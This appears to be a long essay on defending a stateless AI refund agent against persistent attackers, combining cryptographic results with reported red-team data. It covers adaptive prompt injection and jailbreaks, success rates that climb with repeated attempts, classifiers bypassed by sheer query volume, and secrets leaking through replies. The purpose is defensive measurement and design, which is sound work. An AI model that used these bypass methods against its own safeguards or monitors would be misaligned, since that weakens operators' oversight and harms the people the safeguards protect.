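Bloom filters benefit much more from a secret key. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, such as a list of approved email senders. It always accepts members of the set, but to save space it also accepts a small share ε of everything else. In *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, Naor and Yogev (2014) asked whether an attacker who sees many of the filter's answers can find new wrong acceptances at a rate above ε.

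They proved that a key of λ bits is enough to prevent it. The filter scrambles each input with a pseudorandom permutation, which looks random to anyone without the key, and then looks up the result. Since the attacker can't predict how the filter will scramble the next input, choosing that input cleverly gives almost no advantage. This holds for any polynomial number of queries, even if the attacker knows the entire stored set.

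The key stops the attacker from learning which addresses to try next, but it does not lower ε. The attacker can still retry blindly, and the operator can estimate that risk with the first formula. If ε is 1%, an attacker who tries 100 unapproved addresses has about a 63% chance that the filter accepts at least one. An ordinary filter will also accept that address again the next day.

Naor and Yogev also found that a Bloom filter needs cryptography even if it changes its memory after every query. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) calls such filters "unsteady" and ordinary ones "steady". If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient attacker could learn to predict the wrong acceptances of any useful filter of either kind. Against attackers with unlimited computing power, Naor and Yogev built a filter that withstands a fixed number of queries t, but its memory grows in proportion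 to t.

### Answering questions about private data

A research group with data on n people may want to answer outsiders' questions about what fraction of the population those people came from has some property. The answers should be accurate for the whole population, not just for the sample. If the outsiders write all their questions in advance, the group can answer almost exponentially many (in n) just by reporting the fractions in its sample. Adaptive questions are much harder to answer, because earlier answers can reveal who is in the sample, and an outsider can then ask a question for which the sample is unrepresentative.

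*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) proves that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions from a sample of n people. Earlier work had shown that an efficient method can answer nearly that many. For a sample of 1,000 people, the limit is on the order of a million questions, though the theorem describes how the limit grows with n and does not give an exact number. In this setting, the attacker uses encryption to hide information in the questions from whoever answers them.

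With unlimited computing time, the group could answer exponentially many adaptive questions, unless the data contain very many attributes for each person. Steinke and Ullman show that with roughly n² attributes, the limit of about n² questions applies even with unlimited computing time.

Dwork, Naor and Vadhan (2012), in *The Privacy of the Analyst and The Power of the State*, compare stateless and stateful defenders under differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any answer. A defender can meet this requirement by adding random errors to its answers. The paper proves that with n records, a stateless defender can answer no more than about n² questions with useful accuracy, while a stateful one can answer exponentially many. The stateful defender can answer more because it can coordinate its errors across related questions,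 while a stateless defender has to choose each error without knowing what else the attacker has asked.

Few real systems could use this advantage in full. Dwork and colleagues cite a later proof by Ullman that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a stateful defender cannot efficiently answer many more than n² arbitrary questions if the set of possible records is large. The benefit of memory therefore depends on whether the defender has enough computing time to use the exponential methods instead of the efficient ones.

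Their definition of "stateless" also covers a group of servers that each answer one question and do not communicate during the attack, even if they started with the same data and the same random numbers. This matters for the shop because ten copies of a stateful agent running without a shared record would each have no information about the tickets the others had handled.

### Where a key or memory would help

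The table compares the defenders in these proofs.

| Defender | Limit on adaptive queries | Does a secret key help? | Does state help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial | Hiding the weights is not enough | Open question for filters that operators retrain |
| Linear sketch | Polynomial | No | Outside the theorem; extra copies raise the limit for some sketches |
| Bloom filter | Any polynomial number is safe with a key | Yes, but blind retrying still works | It cannot replace cryptography |
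| Efficient data analysis | About n² | No | Not beyond about n² |
| Private answers, stateless | About n² | No | Yes, but answering far more takes enormous computing time |

A key can protect a Bloom filter by scrambling each string before it is looked up, which works because the filter only has to recognise exact strings. The refund agent cannot use this defence because it has to understand what the customer wrote, and scrambling would make the ticket unreadable.

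The shop could use a key for the parts of the decision that do not depend on a customer's story. For example, the courier could give customers a random 128-bit code whenever it confirmed a lost parcel, and the shop's software could require a valid code before paying. Each guess at a code would then have a 2^−128 chance of success, however persuasive the ticket was. The shop would still need another way to handle claims the courier could not confirm, and the number of attempts would matter as much as before for those claims.

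## Measure how success grows with repeated attempts

The formulas for repeated attempts require a success rate, which the shop can get only by attacking its own refund agent and counting how often the attacks succeed. Many published tests send each attack once and report the average, which describes an attacker who gives up after one ticket. The shop has to send a hundred tickets to measure how likely an attacker is to succeed by the hundredth.

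### Setting up the test

The shop can test a copy of the agent that has the live agent's model, policy and software but pays no real money.

1. Write a list of goals before starting. Each goal is one false claim with its own order details, and an attempt succeeds if the software approves the refund.
2. Decide what the attacker sees after each ticket. A real customer reads the reply and knows whether the money arrived, so the test attacker should get both.
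3. Start a fresh session for every ticket, but let the attacker keep all the earlier tickets and replies.
4. Tell the attacker how the agent and its defences work, and allow any change of method along the way.
5. Fix the number of tickets per goal, for example 1,000, and record which ticket succeeds first.
6. Report the share of goals the attacker achieved within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tickets.
7. Send honest claims as well, and report the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless queries that the defence blocks.

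Telling the attacker about the defences follows the usual assumption in security research that attackers know a system's design, since designs tend to leak eventually. The honest claims matter because without them, an agent that refused every refund would get a perfect score.

It also helps to repeat the test with the agent's replies hidden from the attacker. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* did this with 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Prompts from a fixed list, sent once each, succeeded for 33 requests. An attacker with ten attempts succeeded for 72 when it could read the replies, and for 70 when it knew only that each attempt had failed. With the paper's strongest defence in place, these figures fell to 11, 48 and 41. Most of the rise with repeated attempts therefore didn't depend on reading the replies.

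Jain and colleagues seemed to find the opposite, since their attackers did much worse without their history. But removing the history probably also removed the attacker's record of what it had already tried, which the attacker with hidden replies presumably still had. The two studies also used different tasks and models. Neither study shows how much the replies of the shop's own agent help an attacker, so the shop needs to run this comparison itself.

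A single run also gives little information about any one goal. When the same researchers repeated their adaptive attack with new random choices, the totals did not change, but about a quarter of the individual requests had a different outcome. Repeating a test of this size is practical. Each request took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the eight full adaptive runs, with 300 requests each, took about 165 hours in total.

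### Counting attempts and counting goals

A tester can measure success in two ways. The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The per-goal rate is the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeded, and it depends on how many attempts the attacker had.

Suppose the shop tests two agents with 100 false claims and 100 tickets per claim. The first agent has a 1% chance of approving each false ticket, so the attacker gets a refund for about 63 of the claims. The second agent always approves one particular claim and never approves the others, so the attacker gets a refund for one. Both agents have a per-attempt rate of 1%, so a test with only one ticket per claim could not distinguish them.

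Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the company's tests of the new model, gives both rates. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that hid instructions in material a coding agent would read, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. The retry formula would have predicted about 27 if every scenario had been equally vulnerable, so the successes must have been concentrated in a few scenarios.

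Successes were even more concentrated when Opus 5 operated a computer through its graphical interface. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 of 2,800, and all of these successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, so the overall average would greatly understate the risk to a company whose product resembles that scenario.

If the attempts come from a fixed list and their order does not matter, the tester can work out the results for smaller budgets from one long run. With c successes in n attempts, the chance that k attempts picked at random include at least one success is

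1 − (n − c choose k)/(n choose k),

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from n. For 15 successes in 200 attempts, ten random attempts would include a success about 55% of the time. This shortcut does not work for an adaptive attacker, whose 150th ticket may build on the previous 149. The tester then has to keep the attempts in order and average over several complete runs.

### Adaptive tests of twelve defences

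In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker: a method that uses the model's internals, a program trained by reinforcement learning, an automated search, and more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, they picked the kind they thought most likely to succeed. They did not tightly limit computing power, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

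Two of the defences that only add instructions to the prompt, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Training a model on known attacks did not protect it much better. The success rate against one such model, MetaSecAlign, rose from 2% to 96%, and against another, Circuit Breakers, it reached 100%.

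The search also defeated separate detectors that screen text for attacks, succeeding more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. It received each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker would rarely see. But the human attackers had only limited feedback and still found 123 successful injections under the strictest setting. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

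Some defences depend on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The search succeeded against one of these, MELON, 76% of the time without any knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Hundreds of people worked on the same problems, so this doesn't mean that any one person would have succeeded in every case.

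Nasr and colleagues showed that these defences can fail, but they did not report success by number of attempts because they were testing whether a determined attacker could get through at all. They also tested most defences on the benchmark from the paper that introduced each one, so the attack success rates of 71% for PIGuard and 96% for MetaSecAlign are not directly comparable.

Fixed tests can also fail to show which of two defences is better. In the layered-defence paper, Spotlighting and a reminder to refuse harmful requests looked about equally good on the model Llama-3.1-8B, with fixed prompts succeeding 7% and 8% of the time respectively. With ten adaptive attempts, the attacker succeeded for 31.3% of requests against Spotlighting and 16.3% against the reminder.

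### Government tests and system cards

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an early measurement of repeated attempts, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It tested whether prompt injection could hijack agents into carrying out five harmful tasks. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every task had had a 57% success rate per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder for the attacker than others.

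Designing attacks for this model raised the success rate more than repeating attacks did. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81%. CAISI measured both rates on tasks that the attackers had not used for practice, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces. The refund agent's attacker might therefore succeed with attacks developed on a different shop's agent, if both shops use the same model.

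CAISI later helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. The participants hijacked every model at least once.

Few developers publish attack success rates by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic did so in its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google and Meta published nothing comparable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 were again averages per attempt: 3.77% for the Sol version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

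By those averages, Luna is slightly safer than Sol and Terra. In Anthropic's July card, however, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The two companies used different attacks and scenarios, so neither result disproves the other. But a customer who saw only the averages wouldn't know how well Luna resists a persistent attacker.

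An attacker's chance of success can depend as much on the agent's task as on the model. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attacker's chance of success rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With extra safeguards, the chance by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

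Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a newer benchmark, which Gray Swan built from attacks submitted to its competitions. The table shows the chance that an attacker has succeeded after a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

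The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

In the July card, Opus 5 was at only 2.0% after 15 attempts. The difference doesn't mean the model got worse, because the tests changed between the two cards. Gray Swan increased the number of scenarios from 28 to 37 and the number of attacks from 1,130 to 1,804, and in the September tests, safety classifiers passed some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Only figures within one card are comparable, and even those are for an attacker who reuses old attacks instead of adapting.

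The September card also reports adaptive attacks on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan ran its existing automated attacker and a stronger version trained for longer on more varied attacks. Each cell gives the per-attempt success rate and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models could reason before acting. The "probes" in the last column are an extra safeguard that checks material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

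| Model | Existing attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 | 34.09%, 39 of 40 |

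Opus 5 had the second-lowest attack success rate per attempt against the existing attacker and the highest against the stronger one. The probes then reduced its rate by four fifths, which is valuable against someone who gets only one attempt. With 200 attempts, however, the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios, the same number as without the probes.

The results for Fable 5.1 mostly describe Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, the classifiers passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came from those requests, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The relevant figure for customers is still 56.87%, because they use the whole product, but it doesn't measure Fable 5.1 itself.

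Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive" because real attackers usually cannot train on the exact scenarios they will face, and they risk detection if they keep trying. Both points are reasonable for many products, but they offer the refund agent little protection. Its attacker can practise on the real agent, and repeated attempts are risky only if somebody notices the repetition, which a stateless agent cannot do.

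### Errors in the measurement

Any such result applies only to the version of the agent tested. Anthropic published a card for its next models two months after the September one, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews it. The shop should repeat its test whenever it changes the model, the policy or the tools, and record the settings each time. Gray Swan discovered that the models' reasoning had been on in some of its earlier runs that were labelled as having it off.

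Many tests use a language model or a classifier to judge whether an attack succeeded, which introduces another kind of error. Nasr and colleagues warn that these judges can be fooled in the same ways as the models they assess. If a judge wrongly counts only 1% of failed attempts as successes, a perfectly secure agent will appear to fail on about 63% of goals within 100 attempts. A judge that misses real successes makes the agent look safer than it is, and may lead an adaptive attacker to abandon an approach that was working.

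The shop can avoid most of this because its software records every approved refund, and the testers know that every claim on their list is false. Tests of harmful advice have no such record, so someone should check at least a sample by hand.

If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 1.5% for 200 attempts. Willison (2026) discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts and pointed out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. Even if future attackers were no better, the upper limit would be 0.05% per attempt, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts would be over 99%.

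### Forecasting beyond the last attempt

Extending a success curve from 100 attempts to 100,000 is unreliable. Figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025 show large errors even over a much shorter range. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A constant success rate of 4.7% per attempt would give 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100. A Beta distribution, which allows some goals to be harder than others, predicts about 85% for 100 attempts when fitted to the results for one and ten. This is closer, but still much too high.

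Forecasts can also be much too low if an attacker finds a better method. Opus 5's 2.68% against Gray Swan's existing attacker gave no reason to expect 90.93% against the next one. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues do not cover this case because they assume that attackers do not adapt.

Ordinary attackers can also afford very large numbers of queries if each query is cheap enough. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two safety classifiers that judge one exchange at a time were bypassed after about 660,000 and 800,000 queries, which cost about $330 and $210 respectively. The accounts used were exempt from bans.

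## Reduce what each reply reveals

When queries cost a fraction of a cent, the shop can't rely on an attacker running out of money. It can still make each reply less useful to the attacker without memory, by treating every ticket the same way. The shop can hide the model's internal signals, word all refusals alike, hold back decisions, send replies at fixed times, or reduce randomness. Most of these measures also make the agent worse for honest customers.

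### Token probabilities and visible reasoning

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. Some suppliers let developers see these probabilities, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Either the probabilities or the reasoning can show an attacker how close a refused attempt came to succeeding. If the probability that the refund agent's reply would start with "Approved" rose from 1% to 5% between two tickets, the attacker would know the change had helped, even though the agent refused both.

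In October 2025, Kaneko and Baldwin measured how much these signals help. They tested seven models: GPT-4o mini (July 2024), DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), three sizes of OLMo 2 (November 2024 and March 2025), and two versions of Llama 4 (April 2025). Even the newest are now about 20 months old.

The researchers tried to extract an operator's hidden instructions, jailbreak the model, and recover articles they had made it "unlearn". An extraction succeeded if the recovered text closely matched the original, and a jailbreak succeeded if a safety classifier flagged the answer as harmful. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries. The attacker saw the model's answers either alone or with token probabilities, the model's reasoning, or both.

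Adaptive attackers that saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and visible reasoning cut it to a few dozen. A non-adaptive attacker that only paraphrased its request needed far more queries, and token probabilities made no difference because it ignored them.

These figures are rough, and the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The paper's conclusion describes a fall from "thousands of queries to tens" for jailbreaks, which is hard to reconcile with a cap of 2,000, while its results section reports a reduction of about one order of magnitude when the attacker sees both signals.

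The refund shop loses almost nothing by hiding these signals, because its customers have no use for token probabilities and the shop can keep the model's reasoning in its own logs. A company that sells access to a model gives up more, because developers use the probabilities to judge how confident the model is, and visible reasoning helps users spot mistakes. The shop's attacker may still be able to see the probabilities by renting the same model elsewhere.

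Ordinary text can reveal secrets too. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. But the researchers recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro using only the text of replies to harmless, unrelated requests, without any token probabilities. They also recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini, compared with a one in 10,000 chance for a random guess. These are the best results over several settings, and two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable at four digits. Opus leaked much more with a long confidentiality policy than with a one-line instruction. An operator who wants to protect a discount code should therefore leave it out of the prompt.

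### A trend without a theorem

Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated the leakage per query and compared it with the number of queries each attack needed. For adaptive attackers, the slope of queries against leakage on a logarithmic plot was between −0.97 and −1.03 for every model. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. For the paraphrasing attacker, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so the relationship mostly disappeared.

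They explain the trend with a theorem. To reach an error rate of e, it states, any attacker needs at least

log2(1/e)/I

queries, where I is the most information one reply can reveal. As noted earlier, this fails for a yes-or-no question that one truthful reply settles. The formula gives seven queries for an error rate of 1%, 20 for one in a million and infinitely many for certainty, although the attacker needs only one in every case.

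The mistake is in the last step of the proof. By Fano's inequality, the attacker's remaining uncertainty is at least the initial uncertainty minus whatever the replies revealed. The proof correctly adds that the remaining uncertainty is below log2(1/e), but then concludes that the replies must have revealed at least log2(1/e) bits. That does not follow. With one bit of initial uncertainty and e = 1%, the two correct steps together give only

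qI ≥ 1 − 6.64,

which rules nothing out, because the right-hand side is negative. The remaining uncertainty is actually about 0.08 bits at most, so the replies have to supply at least 0.92 bits, and one clear answer is enough. As e gets smaller, the requirement approaches one bit and never exceeds it.

The paper's version for many possible secrets is sound if there are enough of them, which for e = 1% means at least 211 equally likely secrets. Hidden instructions easily meet this condition, although Fano's full bound gives a much higher minimum for them. A jailbreak's label has only two values, success and failure, so the formula has no valid proof in that case. *Spore* (2026), a study of extracting private data, has since used the same formula as its standard of comparison.

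The formula also applies to a different problem from the one a jailbreak attacker faces. Attackers can usually see whether an attempt worked, but they still have to find an input that works.

Kaneko and Baldwin measured the query counts directly, so the counts don't depend on the theorem. The trend is plausible too. When each reply gives only a faint hint, an attacker has to combine many of them, and halving the information in each roughly doubles the number needed. But part of the trend may come from their measure of leakage, which was the information a signal carried about whether the attack succeeded. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, the outcome is so predictable that a signal can carry at most about 0.011 bits about it. At 3%, the limit is about 0.19 bits. A model that is hard to attack could therefore show low leakage and a high query count even if the attacker learned nothing from its replies.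 The shop can reasonably conclude that showing less slows attacks, but it can't convert bits into a guaranteed number of queries.

### Uniform refusals

The refund agent normally writes its own refusals. Instead, the model could output only "approve" or "refuse", and the shop's software could send the same text for every refusal: "We can't approve this refund automatically. You can ask a member of staff to review it." The length and wording of a refusal then can't depend on the ticket.

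In the earlier example of a false claim that needs three acceptable details, this change would raise the average number of tickets from about 30 to 1,000. It may hinder real attackers much less. In the layered-defence experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, hiding the text of the replies reduced the attacker's success only slightly. Those attackers still knew that each attempt had failed, as the shop's attacker would. A uniform refusal hides only the reason for the failure, as identical error messages do in TLS.

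An honest customer who forgot to attach a photograph gets the same message as a liar and has to wait for a member of staff. The shop can prevent some of these delays by listing its requirements on the claim form. Attackers can read the list too, but it is the same for everybody, so they learn nothing more about it by sending more tickets. The shop can also safely explain some refusals based on facts the customer can't change, such as a courier's record of a signature. An attacker might then try a different order, but couldn't get around the record by rewriting the story.

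Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, allows a similar compromise. Claude may withhold its reasons for declining, but it should be open that it isn't helping. By default, it should tell users what it can't help with, whatever the operator's instructions, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It also shouldn't give people a watered-down answer without telling them. By that standard, a refusal can be short as long as it makes the decision clear to the customer.

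*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) proposes misleading the attacker instead. Its defence answers suspected attacks with harmless text that resembles a successful jailbreak, so that the attacker's automated judge stops the search too early. This makes some sense against a program that never checks whether the answer is any good, but the refund agent's attacker would notice that no money had arrived. Worse, an honest customer wrongly suspected of an attack would wait for a refund that was never coming. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude never to create false impressions in a user's mind, which seems to rule out this defence for a model that follows it.

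### Delayed decisions and even response times

The shop could process tickets immediately but announce its decisions once a day. An attacker who needs each answer before writing the next ticket would need a month, rather than an afternoon, to send 30 tickets.

The delay limits the number of rounds but not the number of tickets. In the three-detail example, suppose the replies still show which details the agent accepted. An attacker who sends 30 different tickets on the first day has an 88% chance of finding an acceptable version of all three details that evening, and can combine them the next morning. A daily announcement therefore helps most when the shop also uses uniform refusals. Honest customers may tolerate waiting a day for a refund, since banks often take longer to move the money, but few people would accept that delay from an agent that helps them write software.

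Some operators can withhold the decision altogether. A website that collects reports of abusive posts can thank everyone who sends one and never say what it did. But people whose reports were rejected would not know to appeal or add evidence. The shop can't do this for refunds, because the customer sees whether the money arrives.

Response times are easier to control. If the shop sends every reply exactly ten minutes after the ticket arrives, the delay carries no information. If replies can go out after 10, 20, 30 or 40 minutes, the delay reveals at most log2 4 = 2 bits. Either schedule is better than adding a random delay, which an attacker can average out with repeated measurements. A late reply would also reveal information, so when a ticket takes too long, the shop could send the standard refusal on time and pass the ticket to staff.

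Kaneko and Baldwin mention response times as something attackers can use, but they did not measure them, so the benefit to the shop of hiding them is uncertain. Every customer would have to wait as long as the slower cases take, which hardly matters for email but would ruin a live chat. A chat program also could not display words as the model produces them.

### Random replies

Randomness makes each reply less reliable as evidence, and some defences add it deliberately. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), random feedback misled an attacker that believed every answer. When the attacker repeated each probe and ignored inconsistent results, its attack rate rose by 16.7%.

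Repetition can also defeat a random defence even if the attacker learns nothing from the replies. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. A random defence that is right about an input 99% of the time will probably be wrong about at least one of 100 copies. A deterministic version, which makes its random choices once and keeps them, gives the same answer for that input every time. Averaged over many inputs, both versions are equally accurate on the first try, but only the random one becomes more likely to fail at least once as the attacker resends the same input.

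They tested this on a standard set of small photographs, using a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on what it shows. Against repeated attempts, the random version was less robust than the deterministic one at every setting they tried, including the 100 noisy copies the defence's designers used.

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness wherever possible, but their results include an exception. Another defence, which uses an image-generating model to clean up pictures, classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise each time and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Rotating among three fixed patterns brought it back to 88%. They also cite earlier evidence that randomness helps against attackers who learn from their queries. The repeat attacker they tested doesn't learn, but the refund shop has to expect people who both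 repeat their attempts and learn from them.

Language models have the same problem with repeated requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each request 100 times without changing it, at a common randomness setting. A language model acting as a judge counted the attack as successful for 50% of the requests. With 100 replies per request, the judge had many chances to make a mistake, so the true share may be lower. Kaneko and Baldwin found that reducing the randomness of the models' word choices lowered the measured leakage and increased the number of queries an attack needed. Less randomness may therefore hinder attackers who learn from the replies as well as those who only repeat a request.

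Deriving the agent's random choices from a secret key and the exact text of the ticket, as in the repair for resettable provers, would only stop an attacker from getting new choices by resending the same ticket. Different tickets must still get unrelated choices, or the attacker could predict them, so adding a comma is enough to get a new draw.

Ignoring punctuation and capital letters would stop the most trivial changes, but not a reworded sentence. The shop could instead derive the random choices from the order number, so that all tickets about an order used the same ones. The model's probabilities would still change with the wording, so the same random choices could lead to a different decision. Under any of these schemes, honest customers would also no longer be able to correct an unlucky refusal by resending a ticket.

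A majority vote works better against small changes. Suppose the shop runs the model five times on each ticket, with independent random choices, and pays only if at least three runs approve. A false ticket with a 10% chance of approval in one run then has a 0.86% chance overall, and the chance of at least one refund in ten attempts falls from 65% to about 8%. The vote also raises an honest ticket's chance from, say, 90% to about 99%. The shop has to pay for five runs per ticket, and customers may wait longer. Voting also can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. A false ticket that the model approves in 60% of single runs gets a refund 68% of the time after the vote.

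### Answering by policy

A stateless agent can't know whether a ticket is the first or the thousandth of its kind, but it can choose the reply that would be best if many different people sent the same ticket. Anthropic's constitution recommends this approach, asking Claude to imagine a message arriving from 1,000 different users and describing Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices".

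According to the constitution, some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the harm they could do is small or the answer is very useful to everyone else. The constitution gives the example of a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably tell them what not to combine. Claude should be more cautious if someone requests detailed instructions for making such a gas.

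For the refund agent, the calculation can be quite simple. Let k stand for a kind of sender, such as an honest customer or a liar. The best reply to a ticket m is the reply r that maximises

Σ_k P(k | m) × V(r, k),

where P(k | m) is the share of people sending m who are of kind k, and V(r, k) is the value of giving them that reply. Suppose 1,000 people send the same ticket about a parcel for which the courier has no record. Paying a liar costs the shop $50, and refusing an honest customer costs it $100 in lost business. If 200 of the senders are lying, paying everyone costs $10,000 and refusing everyone costs $80,000, so the agent should pay. If 800 are lying, the costs are $40,000 and $20,000, and it should refuse. The policy changes when two thirds of the senders are lying.

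That share depends partly on the policy, because people will copy a ticket once they discover that it works. If 800 honest customers send it each month, paying stops being worthwhile when attackers send more than 1,600 copies. The agent can't observe these numbers, so someone at the shop has to estimate them from its records and write the resulting rule into the agent's instructions.

Answering by policy makes leakage matter less. An attacker who works out the rule has learned something the shop could have published. If the agent applied the rule perfectly, resending a refused ticket would never help. The agent also wouldn't need to guess whether a customer was lying. The constitution suggests declining in a way that doesn't judge the person and acknowledges that they probably mean no harm. An honest customer may still lose a refund because other people use the same story dishonestly.

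A policy cannot replace a record of what has happened. The constitution suggests that thinking about broad policies can help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. The refund agent could consider that a person claiming $50 for one item might also claim for the other three. But without seeing the other tickets, it could act on that suspicion only by being stricter with everyone who reports one missing item.

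A good policy also doesn't ensure that the model follows it. An attacker can keep submitting tickets, and one may eventually convince the agent that its case is an exception. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. In the same document, Anthropic tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse and can rely on Anthropic and operators, in this case the shop, to have independent safeguards.

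## Limit how many queries an attacker gets

The refund agent can't count tickets, so the software in front of it could count those from each account and pass only the first 20 to the agent. The agent would still be stateless, because a rate limit is memory that the operator keeps outside it.

A customer can increase the count but can't write anything in it, so this kind of memory is hard to poison. All the shop's servers have to share one count, though, or a customer whose tickets reach ten servers can send 200 tickets. The software should also count each ticket before the agent answers it. Otherwise an attacker could send hundreds at once, before the count changes.

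### PINs and login codes

A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, and a program could try them all in moments. It can still protect a smartcard or a security key, because the device stops accepting PINs after a few wrong ones. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's rules for logins, require PINs on such devices to have at least four characters. They allow no more than ten failures in a row, after which the user has to log in some other way. A thief with ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The real chance is higher because many people choose predictable PINs, and NIST recommends six characters and a list of forbidden choices such as 123456.

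NIST normally requires the device itself to keep this count. The count also has to survive a loss of power. Otherwise, a thief could reset the card, as in the attacks Canetti and colleagues studied, and get ten more guesses each time.

NIST limits logins over a network to 100 consecutive failures with one login method on one account. It chose this number by weighing the chance that an attacker guesses a secret, such as a six-digit one-time code, against the trouble of recovering a locked account. Each guess at such a code has a one in a million chance of being right, so 100 guesses give the attacker about a one in 10,000 chance.

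The limit counts only consecutive failures, and NIST recommends ignoring earlier failures once the user logs in successfully. If the account's owner logs in every day, an attacker can make 99 guesses between logins, or about 36,000 in a year, which raises the attacker's chance of success to about 3.5%.

Hourly limits are looser still. OWASP's *Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of version 4 of its security standard for web applications, allows up to 100 failed attempts per hour on one account. An attacker who used every attempt for a year would get 876,000 guesses and have about a 58% chance of getting a six-digit code right. OWASP also lists other controls, such as growing delays between attempts, which would reduce the number of guesses.

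### Forged packets in TLS and QUIC

TLS sends encrypted data in blocks called records. It checks the authentication tag on every record and closes the connection at the first failure. The next connection uses a new key, as with Vaudenay's "bomb oracle", so a forger gets one attempt per key.

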